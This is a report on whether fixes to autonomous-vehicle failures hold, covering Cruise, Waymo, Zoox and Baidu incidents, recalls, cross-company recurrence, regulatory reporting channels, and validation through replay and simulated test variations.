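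In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. The car's software recognized both sections and predicted the movement of the rear one from that of the front, even after the rear section had blocked the car's view of the front. When the bus slowed, the car reacted to the bus's predicted position and braked too late. Cruise corrected the error within days, in a recall of 300 vehicles.

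No repeat of either crash is publicly known. Cruise's driverless cars kept encountering oncoming traffic for more than fifteen months after the left-turn fix, and articulated buses for seven months after the bus fix. San Francisco has plenty of both, so the cars must have had many chances to repeat the mistakes, though few with such an unusual combination of movements. However, both crashes began with a wrong prediction of another vehicle's movement. If that counts as a single type of failure, the left-turn fix held for about eight months, until the bus crash.

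The crash of 2 October 2023 ended Cruise's driverless service. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet underneath it. Quartz also reports that distance, but its short account leaves out the other driver.

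Cruise changed its software to keep the car stopped after a collision of this kind. The November recall covered 950 vehicles, but by then California had suspended the company's driverless permits and Cruise had stopped driverless operations everywhere. Its cars returned to the road in 2024 with people at the wheel, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

There is no record of a repeat, but one was hardly possible because the repair never had to work on a public street without a driver. Supervised driving is a particularly poor test of this repair because the person at the wheel would stop the car after a collision. Cruise could still test the new behaviour in simulation and on a closed track.

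### Zoox and the value of counting near misses

The evidence on Zoox's hard-braking recall comes from an investigation that NHTSA opened in May 2024, after Zoox vehicles braked suddenly and other road users ran into the back of them. The agency found that the system's hard braking had contributed to four collisions (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). Each involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. One of the four was not reportable under the Standing General Order, so anyone relying on the crash reports alone would have missed it.

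Zoox said its software could react too cautiously in certain circumstances and could brake for a collision it wrongly anticipated. An update had reached all affected vehicles by 7 November 2024. Zoox filed the recall in March 2025, and NHTSA counted 258 vehicles in it.

The record contained only four collisions, so a few months without another would have been weak evidence that the fix worked. But Zoox also gave NHTSA data on hard braking itself, identified by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. These events should be far more common than crashes, because a car can brake too hard many times without being hit, so a change in their number shows up sooner. NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025, partly because Zoox's data showed "a resolution of these hard braking incidents after the software update".

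This is better evidence than a lack of news, and better than what Waymo has published for most of its recalls. But the data come from the company itself and cover less than five months. NHTSA's summary doesn't give the number of hard-braking events before and after the update, or the mileage, so outsiders have to trust that the agency examined both.

One of Zoox's later recalls in 2025 involved a wrong prediction. In April, an empty Zoox in Las Vegas collided with a car that had approached from a driveway, because the software expected the car to keep moving but it stopped. Zoox updated its software and filed a recall in May. By then, every Zoox had had the hard-braking update for five months, and that update had also partly addressed wrong predictions about other road users.

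In December Zoox recalled 332 vehicles that could cross the centre line near junctions or stop in front of oncoming traffic. It had counted 62 such manoeuvres since late August, about four a week, and none had caused a crash. At that rate, even a month without such a manoeuvre would be meaningful evidence that the repair had worked, if the cars were still driving the same routes. Zoox does not appear to have published a count since the repair.

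In the table below, the time observed runs to late November 2026 for Waymo and Zoox, and to October 2023 for Cruise, when its driverless service ended.

| Case | Failure class | Narrowest mechanism fixed | Time observed since | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup | Hitting a vehicle on tow | Wrong prediction for a towed vehicle at a persistent angle | 2 years 10 months | None; swerving behind a towed tree if the class includes any towed object |
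| Waymo, utility pole | Hitting a pole or similar permanent object | Low damage score for a pole with no mapped road edge | Almost 2 years 6 months | None; chains and gates if the class includes all fixed objects |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Hitting a gate-like barrier | Faults in detecting the barrier or responding to it | 1 year 11 months | Five chains from April to September 2025 |
| Cruise, left turn | Turning or stopping in the path of oncoming traffic | Wrong prediction that an oncoming car would turn right | More than 15 months | None known |
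| Cruise, articulated bus | Running into the back of a bus | Predicting the rear section from a front section out of view | 7 months | None known |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | Moving off with a person under the car | Misclassifying the collision as a side impact | None in driverless service | None possible in driverless service |
| Zoox, hard braking | Braking hard without need | Excess caution, and wrongly anticipating a collision | 2 years, with data for under 5 months | None by March 2025, on Zoox's data |
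| Zoox, Las Vegas crash | Colliding with a car after mispredicting its movement | Wrong prediction that a car from a driveway would keep moving | About 18 months | Not publicly established |
| Zoox, lane crossing | Entering or blocking the oncoming lane | Crossing the centre line near junctions | About 11 months | Not publicly established |

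## Do the same failures occur in different companies' fleets?

Each company writes its own driving software, so when Cruise corrected the prediction error behind its left-turn crash, Waymo's and Zoox's cars did not change. Another company's passengers benefit only if that company's engineers hear about the crash, check whether their cars would make the same mistake, and fix it if so.

At least two types of failure have occurred in more than one company's fleet. Many cars have stopped in the road at once, and cars have gotten in the way of police officers and firefighters.

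### Many cars stopping at once

When a driverless car can't work out how to continue, it usually stops. This is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but cars that depend on the same server or remote staff can all stop at the same time.

On the night of 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped around San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages that Wired obtained. Cruise had also lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes that May. In August 2023, around ten of its cars blocked streets in the North Beach district, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded during a music festival. A more reliable server would not have helped in August, because the cars still needed the mobile network to reach it.

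Waymo's cars stopped for a different reason. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco. Hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go, and during the power cut they sent so many that a backlog built up.

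A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. In a power cut the cars send 60 a minute, so the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and staff will take five minutes to reach the next request. The waiting cars block junctions, and other Waymos stuck behind them may send requests too.

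Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It planned to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but people will check fewer of the cars' decisions. Only another large power cut would show whether the change works on the street.

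The largest stoppage reported in China happened three months later in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police confirmed the stoppage the next day, attributed it to a "system failure" and reported no injuries. In a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved.

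Some cars stopped on fast roads, and videos showed other vehicles rear-ending them (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). A passenger named Lu spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides. He told City News Service that he couldn't get through on the car's emergency system, and his video shows calls from the rear-seat screen hanging up automatically (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). The app still showed passengers' trips as normal, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

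Experts quoted by Internet Info Agency thought a broken communication link was the likely cause. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary from July, says more confidently that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that made them stop where they were. No official finding appears to be public. The explanation fits the failed emergency calls, but a failure of the whole platform should have stopped far more than 100 cars, since Wuhan had more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Perhaps only part of the platform failed, or many of the cars were parked at the time.

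| | Cruise, June 2022 | Waymo, December 2025 | Apollo Go, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | San Francisco | San Francisco | Wuhan |
| Cars that stopped | Nearly 60 | Hundreds | About 80 to more than 100 |
| What the cars were waiting for | Contact with a company server | Answers from remote staff | Probably contact with the cloud platform, but unconfirmed |
| What set it off | Loss of the server connection | A power cut that turned off traffic signals | "System failure", according to police |

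Cruise's outage had been public knowledge for more than three and a half years when Baidu's cars stopped. If the suspected cause is right, Baidu's cars failed in much the same way, so publicity alone did not protect Baidu's passengers. The lesson of Cruise's outage was less obvious for Waymo, because its cars still had a connection during the power cut. An engineer who concluded from Cruise's outage that connections must be reliable would have been no better prepared for a shortage of staff.

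### Police and emergency scenes

San Francisco's Fire Department kept its own record of driverless cars that interfered with its work. It logged 55 cases in 2023 up to early August, some involving Cruise cars and others Waymo cars. Cars had driven through emergency tape, blocked fire station driveways and stopped with a tyre on a fire hose.

Cruise's cars had trouble with fire hoses more than once. In June 2022 one drove over a hose that firefighters were using. In January 2023 another approached hoses at a fire, and firefighters couldn't stop it until they broke its front window. Cruise may have changed its software between the two incidents, but firefighters still faced the same behaviour.

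The department's list is useful because firefighters recorded incidents involving either company's cars, whether or not there was a crash. It can't show which company's cars behaved better, because it doesn't record how many emergency scenes each fleet passed without trouble. Both companies were also expanding, so more reports each month would not necessarily mean the software was getting worse.

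Waymo operated on the same streets as Cruise and was on the same list, so it had good reason to learn from these cases, but its cars still cause problems at emergency scenes. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, and School Bus Fleet counts at least six similar interventions by first responders. These cars were stuck, whereas some of the cars in San Francisco kept moving when they should have stopped. A fix that makes a car move more readily could help in Austin but make things worse near a fire hose.

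On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall on manual traffic control, in which a person, usually a police officer, directs vehicles by hand. The recall involves a car that moved when it should have waited. The Straits Times reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer, who was then briefly hidden from view.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives more detail, though it is a car-news site's paraphrase of the filing and deserves some caution. In its account, officers were directing traffic at an intersection on 8 May 2026:

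1. An officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it stopped.
2. Vehicles crossing the intersection blocked its view of the officer.
3. The intersection appeared clear to the car, so it moved forward.
4. It collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

The car evidently recognised the signal, because it stopped, but it seems to have lacked a rule that an officer's instruction remains in force until the officer changes it. A human driver would normally keep waiting when a lorry passed in front of the officer. Waymo has not said whether the software discarded the instruction or kept it but gave it too little weight once the road looked clear.

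Cruise's 2023 bus crash came from almost the opposite error, because the software kept relying on a part of the bus that was no longer in view. A general warning that cars mishandle hidden objects would have applied to both crashes, but Waymo's engineers could not have learned from it what to change.

Waymo began installing the hand-signal update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. The school-bus update took about eight weeks from the first incident that Waymo linked to its mechanism. Also on 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280. The recall concerns manual commands at intersections, so the update may not have been meant for a freeway.

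The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers takes to be Waymo's whole fleet. It does not require Zoox or Tesla to do anything, although their driverless cars will also encounter officers who disappear behind passing lorries. Both companies can now read about the crash and reproduce it on a test track with one person and a van. There is no public record of whether either has done so.

### Counting failures across fleets

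Researchers have tried to compare failures across companies using California's disengagement reports. For years the state required companies testing self-driving cars to report each time the software or the test driver ended automated driving. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes over about 1.1 million miles. They attributed 64 per cent of the disengagements to the machine-learning parts of the software, which perceive the surroundings and decide what to do.

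That figure shows that different companies had trouble with the same broad part of the system, but not whether a particular failure recurred. A "perception problem" might be a missed cyclist in one report and a false obstacle in another. Companies described causes in their own words and did not all use the same standard for which disengagements to report. A company could also reduce its disengagement count by testing on easier roads.

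The larger recent studies mostly count crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of driving by the company's driverless cars with human driving. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found that the driverless cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did. This comparison is far more informative than a disengagement count because it accounts for mileage and has a human benchmark.

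But crashes of the same type can have different causes. The intersection category includes both cases in which a Waymo ignored an officer and cases in which another driver ran a red light and hit the Waymo. The category's total could fall even if one dangerous behaviour became more common. The study also covers only one company and combines many software releases, so it can't show whether a fault that one operator fixed persisted at another.

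NHTSA's mandatory crash reports cover all the operators but only partly fill this gap. They can show that some failures recurred, as they did with Waymo and chains, but not that a failure has ended, partly because the reporting order covers crashes and most of these failures don't cause one. None of the eleven closed-lane entries behind Waymo's November recall led to a collision. The reports would also omit a car that blocked a fire engine, unless something hit it.

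The published reports also leave out details that outsiders need. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026 report of a speeding SUV hitting a stopped Waymo. The report gives the time as 2:53 a.m. but not the day or the street names. Without the day, outsiders can't match the crash with police records or work out which software release the car was probably running. The report also wrongly places Scottsdale, Arizona, in California. The copy of a May report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* also omits the day and the road names, so readers can't easily tell whether two crashes happened at the same junction.

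That SUV crash is in the database because an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital. The Waymo was waiting at a red light, so the crash provides little evidence of how well it drives. Someone looking for recurrences has to read many reports like this, and the companies don't all describe similar events in the same words.

The reports also don't show how often each company's cars encountered a given situation. Suppose Waymo reported four collisions with emergency vehicles in a year and Zoox reported one. If Waymo's cars had met 40,000 emergency vehicles and Zoox's 1,000, Waymo would have the lower collision rate, at one in 10,000 encounters compared with Zoox's one in 1,000. Neither company has to publish the number of encounters.

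California may eventually have better data on mass stoppages. In April 2025, its DMV published draft rules that would replace disengagement reports with reports of more specific events, including vehicles becoming immobilised. If every company had to count stopped cars the same way, outsiders could at least check whether one fleet's problem later appeared in another.

### What the law makes companies share

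China's response to the Wuhan stoppage went furthest in making one company's failure a concern for the others. A few weeks later, Beijing suspended new approvals (Gioino, 2026). The pause was nationwide and led to reviews across the industry, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. China allowed approvals again in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), although Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was still suspended on 9 July.

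A draft national standard could have a longer-lasting effect than the pause. According to 凤凰网, drafters finished the text on 16 June and submitted it for approval. The standard would require an ADS to control the car sensibly by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This would cover a lost connection like Cruise's, and probably also a backlog like Waymo's. Companies that have never had a mass stoppage would also have to design for the problem, though the standard can't guarantee that their software will cope.

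American law has no comparable way to turn an incident at one company into a duty for all companies. After investigating an incident, the NTSB can address recommendations to any company or agency. The US transport secretary must reply to recommendations within 90 days but may reject them, and companies may ignore them. After Uber's fatal crash in 2018, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require all companies testing self-driving systems to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary. The NTSB could not impose that requirement itself.

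Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, without establishing blame or liability. They can enter premises and require people to give them information, so a company can't keep the cause of an incident to itself. But their findings could only be advice to other companies unless the government changed its safety requirements or the conditions of a company's authorisation. The government has planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors probably have no driverless-car cases yet.

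Since 2022, European Union rules on approving fully automated vehicles have required manufacturers to report on how their vehicles perform in service. A manufacturer must report within a month any safety-critical problem that needs a remedy, and send regular reports as well. The reports go to public authorities, not to competitors. An authority that sees the same problem in two companies' reports can ask other companies about it, but few driverless services operate in the EU so far, so there may be little to compare.

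The United Nations has been preparing rules with similar reporting duties. A UN working group approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote planned for June. Even if countries adopted it then, the binding version would not take effect until about the start of 2027. It wouldn't bind American operators unless the United States adopted the same requirements.

| Channel | What it can compel | Position in late 2026 |
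|---|---|---|
| NHTSA recall | The company that files it must remedy its own vehicles | In use |
| NTSB recommendation | A reply from the US transport secretary; no action by companies | In use |
| UK inspectors | Companies and witnesses must give information | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| EU in-service reporting | Manufacturers must report safety problems to authorities | In force, with few driverless fleets |
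| UN in-service reporting | Similar reports, in countries that apply the rules | Binding version not expected to take effect before 2027 |
| Chinese national standard | Every company must handle lost connections and failed remote assistance | Draft submitted for approval |

### The case for confidentiality

US Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and several other developers how often remote staff help their cars. Every company refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether another company would run out of remote staff in a power cut, as Waymo did.

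In January 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret, including material on how its cars handle emergencies and on its analysis of crashes. Waymo argued that competitors could benefit from work it had paid for, and that releasing trade secrets would discourage companies from investing in the state. A judge ruled in its favour the following month.

These are reasonable concerns. A detailed account of how a car decides whether to obey an officer could save a rival months of work. Intervention counts can also be misleading, because a company whose cars request help at slight uncertainty will look worse than one whose cars proceed without it. If the public judged companies by these counts, the companies would have a reason to make their cars request help less often, which could be dangerous at a fire or beside a school bus.

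A competitor can learn from a failure without seeing the software behind it. Its engineers can design a test from the description "the car drove on when a lorry hid the police officer", which doesn't include anything about how Waymo trains its networks. Companies could agree to share a short description like this for every serious incident, along with how often their cars meet the situation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has done something similar for aviation since 1976. It collects confidential reports from pilots and others, removes identifying details and makes the reports public.

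Removing the company's name would protect robotaxi operators less than it protects pilots. Only a few companies run driverless cars in any American city, and anyone who read about hundreds of cars stuck at dark junctions in San Francisco would know which company ran them. A system like NASA's might work best for near misses that nobody filmed.

Waymo explained the backlog of requests within days of the power cut, and there is little sign that this gave away anything valuable. Any operator could have used the explanation to calculate how many requests its own staff could handle. After Baidu's system failed in Wuhan, Chinese companies had to review their systems without a published official account of what had gone wrong.

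## How do operators generalise from one incident?

An operator investigating its own car has the sensor recordings, the exact software release and the engineers who wrote it, none of which are available to a competitor reading the news. The operator usually starts by detecting the incident and deciding how urgent it is. Its engineers then search for similar events, diagnose the cause, make a change, test it, release it in stages and monitor the results. At any step, they can end up learning only about the original case.

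### Noticing the incident

A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone finishes its trip normally, so the failure is easier to miss than a crash. To find such cases, Waymo uses an AI model that it calls the Critic. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic checks the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles, for problems ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Riders and local residents also send in reports.

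The Critic may miss some of the same things the cars miss. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company adapts one large model into the driving software, the simulator and the Critic. If that model is poor at recognising a stop arm seen edge-on, a car could drive past the arm and the Critic could rate the drive as normal. Waymo trains the three versions for different tasks, which should reduce this risk, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The cameras on Austin's school buses didn't depend on Waymo software, so they could catch mistakes the Critic might miss.

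### Who decides what at Waymo

According to Waymo's recall filings, its Field Safety Committee acts first, by approving a hotfix or restricting where the cars drive. Its Safety Board then decides whether to file a recall.

| Problem | First event in the filing | First action | Safety Board's recall decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Committee approves the hotfix on 30 October | 2 December, 71 days after the first event |
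| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Committee starts meeting on 20 April and restricts freeway driving | 8 June, after 58 days |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Waymo restricts driving the same day; the filing doesn't name the body responsible | 24 April, after 4 days |

The flood decision was probably quick because the car was swept away, which made the danger obvious without statistics. The school-bus problem involved no collisions. According to the filing NHTSA published, when the committee approved that hotfix, it also began analysing how risky the behaviour was by comparison. An operator that ranks incidents by the harm they caused will be slow to investigate a dangerous mistake that happened to hurt nobody.

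The committee also decides what has to happen before a restriction ends. In April, operational changes were enough to end the freeway restriction. These changes dealt mainly with closures that Waymo could learn about in advance. In May, engineers first had to find and address the root causes of cars driving into closed lanes, according to the freeway filing from NHTSA.

### Searching for look-alikes

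One recording rarely shows which details mattered. If a car hits a ladder at dusk, the cause could be the ladder's thin rails, the dim light or a van in front. Engineers therefore search for other drives where a car encountered something similar, including drives that ended well.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo researchers searched the company's driving logs for rare scenes to put in a public dataset. They sorted drives into eleven categories, such as construction, cyclists and debris, using hand-written rules and a multimodal language model, which can interpret images as well as text. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 per cent of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles.

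The rules relied on labels that other software had added to the recordings, such as the positions of detected objects. A rule that looks for cones can't find a construction zone if the labelling software missed the cones. *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on searching driving data, argues that rule-based methods in general are limited to what people already know and often fail to uncover new kinds of scenario.

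Tesla can also ask its customers' cars to look for examples. In a talk in February 2020, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described a real version of the hidden stop sign in this report's first example. The Batch's *Tesla Parts the Curtain* summarises the method:

1. Engineers noticed that Autopilot had trouble with stop signs partly covered by foliage. One clue was that the boxes the software drew around these signs flickered.
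2. They used images they already had to train a model to detect covered stop signs.
3. They sent that model to the fleet, with instructions to send back similar images.
4. The cars returned tens of thousands.

Tesla was still using this approach in 2022. At its AI Day that autumn, Kate Park of the Autopilot team described the problem of judging whether a car that slows at a junction has stopped. Tesla collected about 14,000 similar videos from its fleet or simulation and added them to its training data, according to 42how (2022).

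Fleet queries are a good way to find the same problem in hundreds of towns. But a detector trained on signs obscured by leaves will mostly find more of those, and it may give a snow-covered sign too low a score for the car to send the image. The flickering boxes are also a clue only when the software detects the sign some of the time, so they can't help engineers find signs it never detects.

### Diagnosing the crash in Tempe

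The Uber crash that prompted Templeton's article is probably the best-documented example of diagnosis and repair. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator supervising from the driver's seat. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk.

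The vehicle's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software interpreted the sensor data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
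| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it didn't connect the positions it had recorded along a line across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

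When the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. At both the start and the end of the delay, preventing the crash required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the system to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in such cases.

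Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when the object's classification changes. This should help with any moving object that the software can't identify, including ones that no engineer has thought of. If Uber had diagnosed the problem as a failure to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, and only trained the network on more pictures of people pushing bicycles, the software might still have lost track of someone pushing a shopping trolley.

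Uber changed other parts of the system too. The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, and it no longer delayed emergency braking. It would also brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. Uber also kept Volvo's built-in emergency braking on, which it had previously disabled whenever its own system was driving. Each change could help even if one of the others failed.

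### What a passed replay proves

Uber then tested a September 2018 version of its software on the crash. The company reported that the new version would have correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the collision.

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. At Uber's old braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop, plus a little for the brakes to respond. That is far less than 88 metres, so small errors in the simulated braking wouldn't change the result, provided that the software would have recognised the pedestrian at that distance.

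It is unclear whether Uber reran the original sensor recordings or a reconstruction of the crash. In its final report, the NTSB wrote that Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash, including the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. But the NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, refers to a simulation of the sensor data from the crash. Rerunning the original recordings would test whether the new software could interpret the laser returns and camera images from that night. A reconstructed scene could be easier to interpret than the real one.

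If Uber used the recordings, the replay shows that the new software interprets that particular input correctly. Engineers can also replay the same recording on every later release to check that the fault has not returned. Tesla also appears to replay past failures when it checks new models, according to a second-hand summary, posted by Sawyer Merritt, of an October 2025 talk by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy.

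The test can't show which change solved the problem, because the September software also contained changes unrelated to the ones Uber had described to investigators. The software might also have passed because Uber had trained its networks on recordings of the crash, but neither NTSB document says whether Uber did this.

A replay also becomes less realistic as soon as the new software drives differently. The recording shows what the sensors picked up from a car that kept going. If the new software brakes, the car should be somewhere else a second later, and other people might react to it. Waymo calls replay alone "insufficient" because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to anything the car does. This matters little in the Tempe test, since the important question was whether the software would recognise the pedestrian before it braked, but it would matter a great deal for an incident in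 which two cars were adjusting to each other as they merged.

Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Varying the scene gives better evidence than repeating it that the braking would work for slightly different pedestrians. However, Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a steady speed, so the test provides little evidence about the problem Uber's software had, which was classifying her and predicting her path.

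### Turning one scene into 360 tests

Waymo now varies scenes on a much larger scale. Its engineers can use text prompts to change the weather or time of day in a real scene, and they can also change the traffic lights and other road users. The simulation is closed-loop, meaning the simulated traffic reacts to the car. According to Waymo, when the Critic flags poor driving, the company generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. In February 2026 the company announced a new simulator, the Waymo World Model, and said its software had already driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026).

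Suppose a driverless car travelling at 35 mph at dusk hits a rolled-up carpet that has fallen off a van and is lying in the lane. The engineers correct the software and build simulated variations of the incident.

| What they vary | Values in the set | Neighbouring cases outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (5) | 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 mph | 65 mph on a freeway |
| Lighting (4) | Daylight, dusk, night with street lights, night without | Low sun shining straight into the cameras |
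| Object shape (6) | Rolled carpet, ladder, mattress, tyre, box, plank | A carpet lying flat, or a tarpaulin flapping in the wind |
| Other traffic (3) | None nearby, a car alongside, a car close behind | A van ahead that swerves at the last moment and reveals the object |

This gives 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 360 tests, a great improvement on one replay. But every test takes place on a straight, dry road with the object lying still. Adding four kinds of weather and five road layouts would bring the total to 7,200, still without a sliding or rolling object. The software also makes every decision itself in these tests, so they don't cover a remote assistant telling the car that the carpet is a shadow.

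If the engineers also train the software on these scenes, they need to keep some back for testing. Keeping back all 60 scenes with a ladder (5 × 4 × 3) would be a better test than keeping back 60 at random, because most of the random ones would differ from a training scene only in the speed or the light. If the software avoids ladders after training only on the other five shapes, it has probably learned something about objects in the road in general.

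All 360 tests can also be wrong in the same way. If the simulated carpet reflects lidar more strongly than a real one, the software may pass every test but still fail to avoid the next real carpet. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another developer of self-driving software, claims a 99.7 per cent "realism score" for its simulator, based on its own method of pairing simulated drives with real ones. Other companies don't publish similar measurements, though Waymo says its simulator is the most realistic yet, based on internal benchmarks. An operator could check for this kind of error by staging a dozen of the 360 cases on a closed track with a real carpet.

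Engineers can also build tests from written reports of other companies' failures, but the tests may not match the reports in every detail. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes an automatic method for turning groups of similar failure records into simulated scenarios. Of 20 scenarios, 17 matched their templates on every main detail. Of the other three, one had a construction zone that should not have been there, and two had the other road user moving in the wrong direction, so passing those two tests would not show that a car can handle the original incident.

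### Releasing the change and watching it

Waymo assesses its software against twelve acceptance criteria before deploying a safety-relevant update, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). The Safety Board also helps decide whether to deploy the update, along with a Safety Framework Steering Committee. The criteria cover overall performance as well as known risks, so a release that fixes one incident but makes the driving worse in other ways should fail.

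A staged release limits the harm from a bad update, but the early evidence comes from a narrow range of conditions. Uber returned to public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It reported that removing the braking delay had not increased false alarms. That result may not hold at higher speeds. The Tempe car had been driving at up to 45 mph, where there is less time to distinguish a real hazard from a false one and braking hard for a false alarm is more dangerous.

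After a release, engineers have to decide what to count. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring as a way to check whether the cars meet the measures on which Waymo based its approval. Monitoring can therefore miss failures that those measures don't cover. For example, if Waymo had responded to the school-bus hotfix by counting only cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off too early, that number could have fallen to zero while other cars drove past buses without stopping. Counting every car that passed a stopped school bus, whether or not it had stopped first, would have caught both failures.

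### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, gives engineers a way to think about the cases they haven't tested. It deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera records an object and the software misjudges it. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

- **Known and safe:** engineers have identified the scenario and the car handles it.
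- **Known and unsafe:** engineers have identified it and the car doesn't handle it.
- **Unknown and unsafe:** the car would fail, but nobody has found this out yet.
- **Unknown and safe:** the car would cope, though nobody has checked.

Before the invented crash, a rolled carpet at dusk was an unknown and unsafe case. The crash made it a known case, which stays unsafe until a repair succeeds. If 20 of the 360 variations fail on the first attempt, the engineers have found 20 more unsafe cases without anyone getting hurt. The low-sun case stays unknown until someone thinks to test it or a car encounters it on the road.

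The standard requires operators to fix known unsafe scenarios and search for unknown ones. An operator that only fixes known scenarios will keep learning about new ones from its crashes. Nobody can list every scenario, so the standard allows some unknown unsafe ones to remain, but the operator must set a limit on the remaining risk and show that it has met it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the limit can come from several benchmarks, including crash statistics or the performance of comparable, established systems. Engineers then turn the limit into test targets with clear pass/fail criteria. A lenient benchmark can therefore make a large number of unknown unsafe scenarios look acceptable.

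### Looking past the faulty part

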